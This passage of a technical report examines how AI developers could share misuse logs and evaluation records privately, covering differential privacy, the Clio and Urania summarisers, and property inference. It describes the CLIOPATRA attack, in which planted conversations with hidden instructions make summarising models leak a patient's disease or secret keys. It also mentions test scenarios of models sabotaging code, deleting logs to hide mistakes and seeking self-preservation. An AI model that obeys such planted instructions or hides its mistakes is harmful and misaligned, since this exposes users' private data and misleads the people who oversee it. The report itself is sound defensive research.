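Text generators have the same difficulty. The method in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) deliberately keeps its synthetic texts away from any real text that has too few similar ones. On three of its four datasets, including one of chatbot conversations, 66% to 90% of the real texts had too few similar ones. The synthetic texts for those datasets came close to at most 41% of the real ones, even with no limit on epsilon. The method did much better on Yelp reviews, which resemble one another more.

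### What it costs to keep rare patterns

Raising epsilon is the simplest remedy. At an epsilon of 4, a technique from five accounts appears 97% of the time. But an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a certain account is in the log could then guess correctly up to 98% of the time. Raising delta is a worse trade-off, because with epsilon at 1, a delta ten times as large lowers the threshold by only 2.3 accounts.

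Developers could also pool their counts. If three developers each saw a technique from five accounts, the total is 15 and a joint list has a 79% chance of including it. If all six members of the Frontier Model Forum did, the total is 30 and publication is practically certain. This works only if the counts are summed before noise is added. Secure aggregation can sum them without revealing any single developer's count, but the developers must first agree on a list of techniques to count, which cannot include techniques that nobody has named yet. A person with accounts at two developers also counts twice, and protecting the person instead of the account would raise the threshold to about 28. When only two developers take part, each can subtract its own count from the total to estimate the other's.

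The owner could also wait. If five new accounts use the technique every month, the technique has a 79% chance of passing the threshold after three months and over 99% after four, but other developers stay exposed in the meantime. If the owner publishes a new list of the same accounts every month to see whether the technique has passed, it must count the privacy loss of every list.

The last remedy is to write examples of rare cases by hand and share them outside the differential-privacy guarantee. A specialist reads the entry, works out why the technique succeeds, and writes a new example that works in the same way against the developer's own model. The specialist should start from the technique rather than the user's text, because Amin and colleagues' audit of rewritten records showed that rewording gives little protection. There is no numerical limit on what a hand-written example reveals,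 so this approach depends on human judgement and suits a short list of serious attacks. Forum members already exchange jailbreaks under their agreement, so sharing these examples may need no new arrangement. For most misuse logs, this is probably the only good way to share the newest techniques.

### Examples for training filters

DP text has a better record as training material. *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* (Kurakin and Ponomareva, 2024) describes a safety filter that Google built to check the output of a language model on mobile phones. The real examples of unsafe content were too sensitive to train on directly, so the engineers used DP fine-tuning to make a synthetic version and trained the filter on that. They could then filter, extend and mix the synthetic examples freely. Google found the method good enough to use, but the paper gives no epsilon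 or accuracy for this filter, so we don't know how many attacks it misses because it was trained on synthetic data. Google also used only its own data, so no company had to trust a competitor.

In tests on public reviews and news articles, classifiers trained on synthetic text often did better than classifiers trained with DP on the real text. Kurakin and Ponomareva suggest that the synthetic text benefited from what the language model had learned from public text.

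*Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) measures the loss in accuracy on a medical task, in which classifiers had to recognise a cause of death from a written description. Classifiers trained on real descriptions were right 89% of the time. Those trained on synthetic descriptions were right 87% to 88% of the time without DP, and 84% to 87% of the time at an epsilon of 1, depending on the language model that wrote the text. Adding DP therefore lowered accuracy by at most four percentage points.

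Average accuracy can hide a filter's failure to catch rare kinds of attack, which is the loss that matters most for misuse. If 1% of attacks are of a new kind and the filter misses all of them, the share of attacks it catches falls by at most one percentage point. An approver should ask for the filter's detection rate on each type of attack, including types that few accounts used.

Synthetic versions of small logs are less private and less useful than those of large logs. *SynthTextEval* (2025) tested synthetic versions of a small text collection and found relatively high privacy risks even at an epsilon of 8. The version made with differential privacy was only slightly more private than the version made without it, and training on it produced a less accurate classifier.

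A developer can also invent training examples without using a log. Nvidia generated artificial refusals and jailbreak patterns for its filter *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), to cover harms for which real examples are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for people to write. This puts no user's privacy at risk, but the examples cover only the kinds of attack their makers thought of. Ponomareva and colleagues expect people hired to talk to an AI assistant to vary less and censor themselves more than its real users, and the same is probably true of people hired to attack one. Before approving an exchange, it is worth asking the recipient to train one filter on invented examples alone and another with the synthetic log added. If the second is no better at catching real attacks, sharing the log isn't worth the privacy risk.

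### Sharing summaries: Clio and Urania

A developer might share only descriptions of what its log contains. Two systems for summarising chatbot conversations produce such descriptions, and their designers chose different kinds of evidence of privacy.

Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works as follows:

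1. A small language model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions are to leave out personal information.
2. The software groups similar answers into clusters.
3. It drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
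5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues thought DP was difficult to apply to such rich descriptions, so they used several imperfect layers of protection and tested the result. When they ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. Clio also recovered the right category for 94% of almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, compared with 5% for guessing.

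Liu and colleagues, at Google, designed Urania so that a proof would be possible. It changes the steps that Clio leaves to a model's discretion:

1. The software chooses the centres of the clusters with a DP method and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that look too small.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts.
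4. A language model writes the description from the most frequent keywords alone.

The model that writes the description is never given a conversation, so the guarantee holds whatever that model outputs. The fixed list of keywords also has to come from public data or a DP procedure.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their own simplified version of Clio, because Anthropic has not published Clio's code. They measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each epsilon in the table is the total for the four parts of the procedure that use private data.

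| Total epsilon per conversation | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at an epsilon of 17 to about 300 at an epsilon of 5. The guarantee covers only single conversations, so even at the strictest setting, epsilon would be 100 for an account with 20 conversations. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to later work.

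A language model comparing pairs of summaries chose Urania's over the simplified Clio's 62% to 70% of the time, but this is weak evidence that Urania's are useful. When the model scored the two systems separately, both averaged less than 1.4 points out of 5. In one conversation, a user had asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed this under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An analyst looking for a new kind of fraud would learn nothing from a label like Urania's.

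Liu and colleagues' attack test is too small to show whether Urania or the simplified Clio resists the attack better. They ran each system 200 times on about 100 artificial conversations. Half of the runs included one sensitive medical conversation, and the attacker tried to tell which runs those were. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The attacker's AUC was 0.53 against Urania, at an epsilon of 21, and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With 100 runs of each kind, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

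### Planted conversations

The most obvious way for a summary to leak private information is by quoting the conversations it summarizes. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted identifying strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations and had software describe each cluster of conversations by quoting examples. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that revealed at least one. After Mehta set a minimum cluster size of 25 and removed text that looked like an identifier, no description revealed a planted string, but the number of published clusters fell by 41%. This result is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems, because the removal rules included patterns written to match the planted strings, and real users' identifying remarks don't follow such patterns.

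In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio's approach against an attacker who plants conversations. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. In each run, they mixed 1,000 real chats from a public dataset with one artificial chat about an invented patient. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

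The planted conversations resembled the target's closely enough for the software to put them in the same cluster, and there were enough of them for the cluster to meet the minimum size. They also contained hidden instructions that led the models to include the target's details in the published description. The attacker then looked for a description that matched the known facts about the target and learned the disease from it.

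Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on 100 such patients and built the copy of Clio with language models from four families. In one version of the attack, the attacker used another model to help name a disease every time. In a more cautious version, the attacker named a disease only when a description clearly matched.

| Models in the copy | Disease right, always answering | Cautious attacker gave an answer | Cautious answers that were right |
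|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

Guessing from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time. The paper's most quoted figure, up to 65% of cases, comes from the copy built on Qwen models, which Clio's instructions weren't designed for. The copy built on Claude is the closest to the real system. The attack weakened as the number of chats grew. With 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version exposed 2% of the patients on the Claude copy, which is still a serious leak for a system that promises to protect everyone.

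Clio's last layer of defence, the checking model, flagged none of the 163 descriptions that Annamalai and colleagues gave it, although the attacker had confidently extracted a disease from each. It gave more than half of them its best privacy score, reasoning that they contained no names or addresses. Whether a disease together with an age and a sex counts as private information is debatable, since the instructions to Clio's models mention mainly names, contact details and similar information. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Clio paper promises much broader protection. They also extracted secret access keys, which are clearly sensitive, from 56% of 100 artificial coding chats on the Claude copy.

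Minimum sizes fail against planted conversations. Suppose a developer publishes any technique that at least 14 accounts used. An attacker who wants to know whether a particular customer used one creates 13 accounts and uses it from each. The technique then appears on the list only if the customer used it too, so the attacker learns the answer with certainty. With the noisy threshold of 14.1 at an epsilon of 1, the technique appears 44% of the time if the customer used it and 16% of the time if not. The attacker still learns something, but the ratio between these probabilities is only e, about 2.7, and adding more accounts cannot raise it.

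DP also helped in Annamalai and colleagues' tests, even at values of epsilon that guarantee practically nothing. When they attacked a version of Urania with an epsilon of 25, the cautious attacker's answers were right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. At an epsilon of 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Kairouz is also one of Urania's designers, but the figures against Clio do not depend on the comparison with Urania.

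### Anthropic's response and the outside audit

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing it. By their account, the company replied promptly, commented on the attack's feasibility, and acknowledged the general risk. It was considering better filters for sensitive content at both writing stages and tighter limits on access to the system.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a pilot in which three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, each studied about 250,000 conversations through Anthropic Insights. The researchers wrote the questions and saw only the resulting categories and descriptions. Anthropic then published the same material for anyone to use.

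Before publication, Anthropic gave a security laboratory at Imperial College London two weeks to test the descriptions, with $1,000 of computing credits and an offer of more. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the testers could not identify any user. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project's text. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

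The audit did not cover planted conversations. In its written account of the threats, Anthropic says it considers them impractical because an attacker would not know when a study was collecting data or what its questions were. They would also have to survive random sampling from an enormous amount of traffic, end up in the right cluster and get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues object that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that abusive users already send very large numbers of conversations.

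Anthropic's argument is stronger for studies of ordinary use. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker has to plant about 50,000 to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own conversation has only a one in 1,000 chance of being included. The argument does not apply to a misuse log, because a developer would normally summarise the whole log, which is far smaller than the developer's total traffic, and an attacker can add conversations to it at will by triggering the filter. Attackers can also get many accounts, as the distillation campaigns against Anthropic showed. An approver who receives a Clio-style summary of a misuse log should ask for a test with planted conversations, even if the same software passed an audit on ordinary traffic.

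### From summaries to synthetic records

A summary describes a group of conversations, while a synthetic record imitates one of them. One or two sentences per cluster are too little text to train a filter, but the recipient could ask a language model to write examples that fit the descriptions. Those examples have the same differential-privacy guarantee as the descriptions if a system like Urania produced them, but with a system like Clio, the only evidence of privacy is the attack tests on the descriptions.

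The planted-conversation results apply most directly to synthetic records that a model writes while reading real ones, such as the rewrites that Amin and colleagues audited. Such a model can follow instructions hidden in a record, just as Clio's models did. A misuse log is full of text that people wrote to manipulate language models, so some entries may have this effect even if nobody planned an attack on the log. A generator trained with DP-SGD can still learn from planted text, but its privacy guarantee for the real accounts holds. Hidden instructions can affect noisy counts even less, though a model that sorts conversations into categories can still misclassify some.

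### When the developer never holds the conversations

Some of the logs that developers would share may not exist, because OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it will not keep their prompts or the answers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers of its strongest models to let it keep their data for 30 days, but soon decided to soften this rule.

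Zero data retention makes it hard to notice misuse that develops over many requests. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes OpenAI's planned solution, Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related conversations. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the text. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share more, for example to appeal.

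OpenAI announced the system in August 2026 without publishing the technical details, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the main claim. OpenAI promised a technical paper for September. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, names encryption and protected hardware as possible tools and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems.

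These tools control who can read the conversations but do not limit what the alerts reveal. A severe alert about biological weapons from a company with one research team may reveal a good deal. For sharing between developers, though, a table of alert counts by category and severity is well suited to DP because each customer or account can affect only a few counts. Another developer could use it to see which kinds of misuse are growing. The table could not supply new jailbreaks or training examples, because OpenAI would not have the text of the conversations.

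### Private text that is still dangerous

DP limits what a synthetic log reveals about the people in the real one, but not how dangerous the text is. If 50 accounts obtained the same working instructions for making malware, the generator may reproduce them without breaking its DP guarantee. The public model on which the generator is built may also add harmful details that no user wrote. A generator trained on a misuse log can also write jailbreaks on demand, which is a strong reason to share a fixed file of synthetic logs and withhold the generator.

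Developers cannot rely on automatic filters to clean such a file. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) used language models to write abusive online comments in the voices of invented people. Human annotators told the harmful comments from harmless ones with an average accuracy of 89%. OpenAI's moderation model caught only 37% of one set of these comments and 18% of another, although it caught at least 87% in five existing collections of abusive text. Filters probably miss some synthetic jailbreaks too, and the ones they miss are those another developer would most want and those that would do the most harm if the file leaked.

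In its pilot, Anthropic published most descriptions of misuse but altered or removed those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of the clusters in each study. That rule is sensible for a public release, but in an exchange between safety teams it would remove what the recipient wants most, so the owner has to restrict who may open the file instead.

The owner can also make the synthetic data less dangerous before sharing it. A filter for incoming requests needs only the users' messages, so the generator can omit the model's answers, which contain most of the usable instructions. Reviewers can also delete dangerous synthetic records, provided they do not consult the real log.

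Reviewers should also look for harmless text, because fifteen or more accounts working together can push a phrase of their choice past the noisy threshold. They could, for example, put a competitor's product name in obvious jailbreak attempts. A recipient that trains a filter on the synthetic data may then block ordinary customers who mention the product. DP does not prevent this because it limits the influence of a single account, not of a group.

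## Internal evaluation records and company secrets

An evaluation record often concerns no private individual, because the developer was testing its own model. The developer wants to hide how often the model fails, where its safeguards are weak and which tests the company runs. These are facts about the company as a whole, and record-level differential privacy leaves them almost fully exposed.

Suppose a model fails 600 of 5,000 tests, or 12%, and the developer releases that count with an epsilon of 1 per test. One test can change the count by at most one, so the developer adds Laplace noise with an average size of one test. The released figure has a 99% chance of being within five tests of the truth, so a rival who only wants the failure rate learns that it is between 11.9% and 12.1%. The guarantee still holds, because the figure reveals little about whether the model failed any particular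 test.

Adding enough noise to hide the failure rate would also make the rate useless. Suppose the developer wants to stop a rival from telling a 12% failure rate from a 6% one. Over 5,000 tests, those rates are 300 failures apart, so by group privacy, an epsilon of 1 for the whole difference requires an epsilon of 1/300 per test. The noise added to the failure count then averages 300, or six percentage points. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) note in *Attribute Privacy* that group privacy is only meaningful for groups that are small compared with the dataset, and that differential privacy was designed to let people learn a dataset's overall properties.

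Synthetic transcripts reveal the failure rate in the same way. If the generator is good, about 12% of its transcripts show failures, and a rival who counts them in a file of 5,000 can estimate the rate with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. A generator that produced 3% or 30% instead would misrepresent the model. The transcripts also reveal which tests the developer chose. Differential privacy can hide one test on an unusual subject, but not 200 tests of whether the model would sabotage a certain kind of code, and a competitor can infer from those what the developer is worried about.

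### Property inference

Property inference is an attack that estimates a fact about a whole training dataset, usually the share of records with some property. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, did it in three steps:

1. Collect many samples from the generator.
2. Use a classifier to label each sample as having the property or not.
3. Take the share of samples with the property as the estimate for the real data.

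For GANs trained on photographs of faces, the attack's estimate of the share of men was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. For US census records, its estimate of the share of people in an income group was off by 2.9 points. The attack needs only the generator's output, so the recipient of a synthetic file can run it. Its estimates can also improve attacks on single records. Zhou and colleagues used them to raise the AUC of a membership attack on the faces from 0.52 to 0.61.

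The attack also works on text. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned language models on conversations between patients and doctors. They prompted each model with openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and had GPT-4o label the outputs. For a Llama 3 model trained to write whole conversations, as a generator of synthetic transcripts would be, their estimates of the share of female patients were off by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. About 500 samples were enough to bring the error below two points.

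The attack was less accurate on childbirth, the subject of 10.6% of the conversations. The estimate from the same model's output was off by 4.6 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the original model less likely to write about childbirth. A generator might underrepresent dangerous subjects in evaluation records for the same reason, but a developer could not rely on that.

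Huang and colleagues accept that a useful model must reveal some properties of its data. They expect the secret properties to be largely irrelevant to the model's purpose, as customers' incomes are to a customer-service model. Evaluation records are a harder case because the secret may be how often and where a model fails, which is usually what the recipient wants to know.

Companies that train a model together expose more. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) showed in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that one participant can learn facts about another's data that are unrelated to the shared task. They used the updates to a gender classifier to infer whether the people in another participant's photographs wore glasses, and when a certain person first appeared in them. A developer might similarly learn when its partner started a new kind of test.

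*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is not a significant privacy risk, because it reveals general facts about a dataset rather than facts about a particular person. The paper makes an exception for a participant whose whole dataset describes one person, such as health measurements on a phone. The argument is fair for personal privacy, but it doesn't apply to a company that needs to keep a general fact about its data secret.

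Deleting the sensitive column does not work either, according to *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), because other columns correlate with it. A developer that removes the scores from its evaluation records still leaves transcripts that show whether the model finished the task.

### What privGAN-type attack tests miss

The attack tests published for privGAN-type schemes do not measure any of this, because they check only whether an attacker can recognise training records. A generator that reproduced the 12% failure rate exactly but memorised no records would get the best possible score. Audits of record-level and user-level guarantees do not measure this kind of leak either. PrivGAN's penalty for recognisable fakes may blur the differences between owners, but its designers did not measure by how much.

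In a more suitable test, the tester makes versions of the real records with failure rates of, say, 4%, 8%, 12% and 16%, trains a generator on each, and gives an attacker the synthetic files without the rates. The attacker then estimates the failure rate behind each file. The leak is how much smaller the attacker's average error is than that of someone who guesses without seeing a file.

### Owner-level DP with two or three owners

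A DP guarantee for an owner's whole contribution would cover company-level facts, but it needs many owners to keep the error small. Suppose several developers publish only the average of their failure rates, with an epsilon of 1 for each developer. Each rate can be from 0% to 100%, so one of n developers can move the average by up to 100/n percentage points. Laplace noise would add an average error of the same size.

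| Developers taking part | Average error in the published rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points |
| 3 | 33 points |
| 6 | 17 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points |

If all six members of the Frontier Model Forum took part, a true average of 12% could easily come out as 29% or −5%. The developers could agree to count any rate above 20% as 20%, which would cut the noise to a fifth of its original size. Even with that cap, the error would average almost seven points if only three developers took part.

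A shared generator is harder to protect than a single number. When Melis and colleagues tried DP for whole participants, the joint model failed to converge because the method is meant for thousands of participants. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) adds that choosing participants at random in each round normally strengthens DP, but when there are only a few institutions, all of them usually take part in every round. The paper suggests that each institution instead protect its individual records at its own epsilon. This suits hospitals, whose main duty is to their patients, but it does not hide a developer's failure rate.

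If a single developer supplies all the records behind a file, owner-level differential privacy with a small epsilon would require the file to look nearly the same whatever those records contained, so the recipient would learn almost nothing from it.

### Naming the secret: Pufferfish and attribute privacy

Instead of hiding its whole contribution, an owner can specify which facts to hide and let the rest through. The Pufferfish framework, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala published in 2014, generalises DP in this way. As *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) explains, the owner has to choose

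- the secrets, which are facts about the data that it might want to hide,
- the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and
- the distributions that could have produced the data, each of which represents something an attacker might believe.

A procedure M then has to satisfy

P[M(X) ∈ T | sᵢ, θ] ≤ e^ε × P[M(X) ∈ T | sⱼ, θ] + δ

for every chosen pair of secrets sᵢ and sⱼ, every distribution θ and every set T of outputs. X is a dataset drawn at random from θ. Ordinary DP compares two datasets that differ in one unit, while this definition compares the datasets in which one fact is true with those in which another is true. For example, sᵢ could be "the model fails less than 10% of the tests" and sⱼ "it fails 10% or more". With an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, a rival who starts with even odds between the two could then be right at most 73% of the time.

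Attribute privacy applies this framework to the columns of a table. Zhang and colleagues distinguish secrets about the dataset itself from secrets about the process that produced it. A hospital may want to hide what share of its own patients have a disease, even if everyone knows how common the disease is in the population. A drug company may want to hide how well a drug works. For an AI developer, the equivalents are the failure rate in one set of tests and the model's underlying tendency to fail.

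Their main mechanism for the hospital's kind of secret releases one statistic, F:

1. Find Δ, the most that the secret could change the expected value of F.
2. Compute (cΔ/ε)², where c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).
3. Subtract the variance that F has anyway when the secret is fixed, because natural variation also helps to hide the secret.
4. If the result is positive, add normal noise with that variance. Otherwise, release F unchanged.

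Suppose a developer wants to publish the average length of its test transcripts without revealing whether the model failed 5% or 15% of the tests. Failed attempts average 40 messages and successful ones 20, so the expected average is 21 messages at a 5% failure rate and 23 at 15%, and Δ is the difference, 2. With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001, c is about 4.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of almost 10 messages, which is far too much for a figure of about 22. If failed and successful attempts were equally long, Δ would be zero and the developer could publish the exact average. The method therefore adds more noise to statistics that are more closely related to the secret.

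*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) tested a related definition, distribution privacy, against an attacker who used released statistics to decide whether a sensitive income-related share was 45% or 55%. Without protection, the attacker was right 75% of the time. With an epsilon of 0.1, that fell to nearly 50%, about the same as guessing.

These guarantees are harder to use than DP. They cover only attackers whose beliefs match one of the chosen distributions, so the approver has to judge whether the list includes what a competitor might know. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) describes the general framework as hard to work with and to build mechanisms for. Zhang and colleagues designed efficient mechanisms for answering questions about the data, not for producing a file of transcripts. Researchers are still studying how the guarantees combine over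 several releases, for example in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026).

### Summary-statistic privacy

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, start from an owner who wants to release a whole dataset but hide one statistic, such as its mean. They measure the risk as the best chance that any attacker has of guessing the secret to within a tolerance t:

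Π = max P(|guess − secret| ≤ t), taken over all attackers

They measure the harm to the data as distortion, which is how far the values would have to move, on average, to turn the released distribution back into the real one. The figure is for the worst case. To hide a mean, the owner does the following:

1. Divide the range of possible means into bins of width s.
2. Find the bin that contains the real mean.
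3. Add the same amount to every value, so that the mean moves to the middle of its bin.
4. Release the shifted data.

If the attacker initially considers every mean in the range equally likely, the chance of guessing the real mean to within t (Π) is at most 2t/s, where s is the bin width, and the distortion is s/2. Suppose testers need 72 minutes on average to get past a model's safeguards, and the developer uses ten-minute bins. The developer adds three minutes to every time, so the released data has a mean of 75. A rival who knows the method learns that the real mean is between 70 and 80 minutes, but has at most a 20% chance of guessing it to within a minute.

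The worst-case distortion here is five minutes, and Lin and colleagues prove that no method could give the same protection with four minutes or less. Cutting the rival's chance to 10% would require bins 20 minutes wide and a distortion of up to ten minutes. All the protection comes from making the average wrong, so a recipient who wanted the average would learn just as much from the range.

Adding separate noise to each value works much worse than shifting the data, because the errors cancel out in the average. Lin and colleagues tested this on the daily views of 117,277 Wikipedia pages, with the mean as the secret. Two methods that add noise to every value distorted the data but gave the mean little protection. Shifting the data reached the theoretical limit on the study's simplified measures. A DP method fell in between, because it sorts the values into bins before adding noise.

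The method protects one secret at a time and has no rule for repeated releases. Suppose the developer releases the same data again, with bins that start five minutes lower. The first release puts the mean between 70 and 80 minutes and the second between 65 and 75, so a rival knows that the mean is between 70 and 75. The rival's chance of guessing it to within a minute has doubled to 40%.

### Changing the proportions

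If the recipient wants to know what failures look like but not how common they are, the owner can change the proportions before training the generator. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found this kind of re-sampling highly effective against property inference, while noise-based defences appeared ineffective. A developer with 600 failures and 4,400 successes could train on 600 of each, and about half the synthetic transcripts would show failures whatever the real rate was. It should choose the file's size independently of the number of real failures, because a balanced file of 1,200 records suggests that there were 600.

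Three of the researchers who developed summary-statistic privacy had earlier helped build a similar option into DoppelGANger, a GAN for business data. For *Using GANs for Sharing Networked Time Series Data*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2019) talked to large data holders, who worried about revealing what equipment they owned and used. Each record in their data has a description, such as a hardware type, and a series of measurements, such as memory use over time. One part of DoppelGANger generates the descriptions, and another generates measurements to match.

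After training, the owner can retrain the first part of the generator alone to produce any mix of hardware. The recipient still sees how each type of machine behaves, but not how many of each the owner has. This works best for small changes. If the owner greatly increased the share of large computing jobs, a real system would eventually run out of memory, and the generator has no data on what happens then.

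DoppelGANger does not solve record-level privacy. Training it with DP destroyed the time-based patterns in the data, even at moderate levels of protection. A membership attack on it was right only 51% of the time (guessing gives 50%), but this rose to 99.5% when the training set had just 200 records. Evaluation records could be similarly exposed, since a set of tests may be no larger.

Changing the overall proportions of successes and failures also preserves comparisons between categories. Suppose 1,000 of the developer's 5,000 tests concern chemistry, and the model fails 300 of those and 300 of the other 4,000. If the developer randomly cuts the successes to 600 to match the failures, about 95 chemistry successes and 505 others remain. The odds of failure are 5.3 times as high in chemistry as elsewhere in both the real and the balanced data. A rival therefore learns where the model is weak,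 and if the developer has ever published the failure rate for one category, the rival can calculate the rate for the other. Balancing each category separately would prevent this, but the recipient would no longer learn which tests are hard.

An owner that plans to share the generator can also adjust it after training. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) rewarded a finished model for output that brought the share of some property closer to a target. In one test, 12.7% of the medical conversations concerned digestive disorders and the target was 5%. An attacker's estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points before the adjustment and by four to five points after it.

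In another test, with new prompts, the frequency of the word "her" still followed the real share of female patients almost as closely as it had before the adjustment. The evidence for this defence also comes from an attack test, which covered only the two attacks already known to work on language models.

### Are synthetic evaluation records worth having?

Even if the company's secrets were safe, the recipient might gain little. A synthetic transcript only shows what the generator can write, so unlike a real one, it is not evidence that a model did something under certain conditions. If a synthetic transcript shows a model deleting a log to hide a mistake, the recipient cannot tell whether the real model did this or the generator combined two unrelated incidents, and there is no original run to repeat.

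Generating synthetic records does not make a small test more informative. If a model fails 12 of 100 tests, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 6% to 20%. If the developer generated 5,000 synthetic transcripts from those 100, the failure rate among them would look accurate to within one percentage point, but the uncertainty about the model would be as large as before. Differential privacy adds to the problem, because it works badly with so few records and tends to drop a failure that occurred only once.

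Synthetic transcripts are more promising as training material. A developer could use them to train software that watches for signs of sabotage, where it matters less whether a particular model did exactly what the transcript shows. The owner can also freely change the mix of transcripts. But the recipient should first try testing its own models, which may produce real transcripts of the same kind.

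### Alternatives

Other arrangements give the recipient better evidence.

| Arrangement | What the recipient gets | Evidence about the real model | Who sees the internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | Artificial transcripts | Weak | Nobody outside, apart from what leaks |
| Publishing rates | A number or a range | The developer's word | Nobody outside |
| Testing each other's models | Its own test results | Direct | Nobody outside |
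| Outside evaluator | A report, or confirmation of a claim | Direct, if the evaluator is competent | The evaluator |
| Secure hardware | The result of an agreed calculation | Good, if the inputs are genuine | Nobody outside, if the hardware works |

When the recipient needs the failure rate, the simplest choice is to publish it with the number of tests and the test conditions. A developer that won't give the exact rate can publish a range, such as 10% to 20%. This protects the exact rate as well as shifting the data would, and it creates no false records. Publishing also avoids a private exchange of rates between rivals, which competition law may restrict. However, outsiders cannot check the published figure, and two companies' rates are comparable only if their tests are similar.

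Developers can instead test each other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that the two companies did this and published their results simultaneously in August 2025. They used simulated scenarios to look for cooperation with misuse, flattery of users, sabotage and attempts at self-preservation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse.

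Each company learned how a real model behaved without either one handing over its internal records. But the tests covered only public models, so they left out GPT-5, which was not yet available. A company that agrees to such tests also lets a competitor look for its weaknesses and cannot control what the competitor finds.

An outside evaluator can test unreleased models and read the real records without passing them on. It could confirm, for example, that a model fails fewer than 15% of a certain set of tests. The developer has to trust the evaluator with everything it sees, and the result still depends on how the evaluator runs the tests. In a pilot exercise, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, tested the same model on two software platforms and documented their methods so they could discuss how the differences affected the results.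 An evaluator that tests several companies' models in the same way can make comparisons that the companies' own records would not support.

With secure hardware, two developers send encrypted records to a protected part of a processor, which runs a program both have approved and releases only the result. They have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and someone has to check that the records are genuine. They also have to choose a result that doesn't reveal too much. If the program released the average of their two failure rates, each developer could work out the other's rate from the average and its own. A list of the shared tests that both models failed would reveal less about the other developer's overall rate and would give both something specific to fix.

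## What regulators, standards and competition law ask for

How data-protection law treats a misuse log depends mainly on whether anyone could still identify the people in it. The law mostly doesn't apply to evaluation records, because they describe a model, unless the tests reuse real users' conversations. Competition law covers what rival companies learn about each other, which can include the company-level facts that record-level and user-level DP leave visible, so a synthetic file can comply with either body of law and still break the other.

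### When a generator counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to call their synthetic data anonymous. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how to test that claim for AI models. The test would apply to a generator that one developer gives to another.

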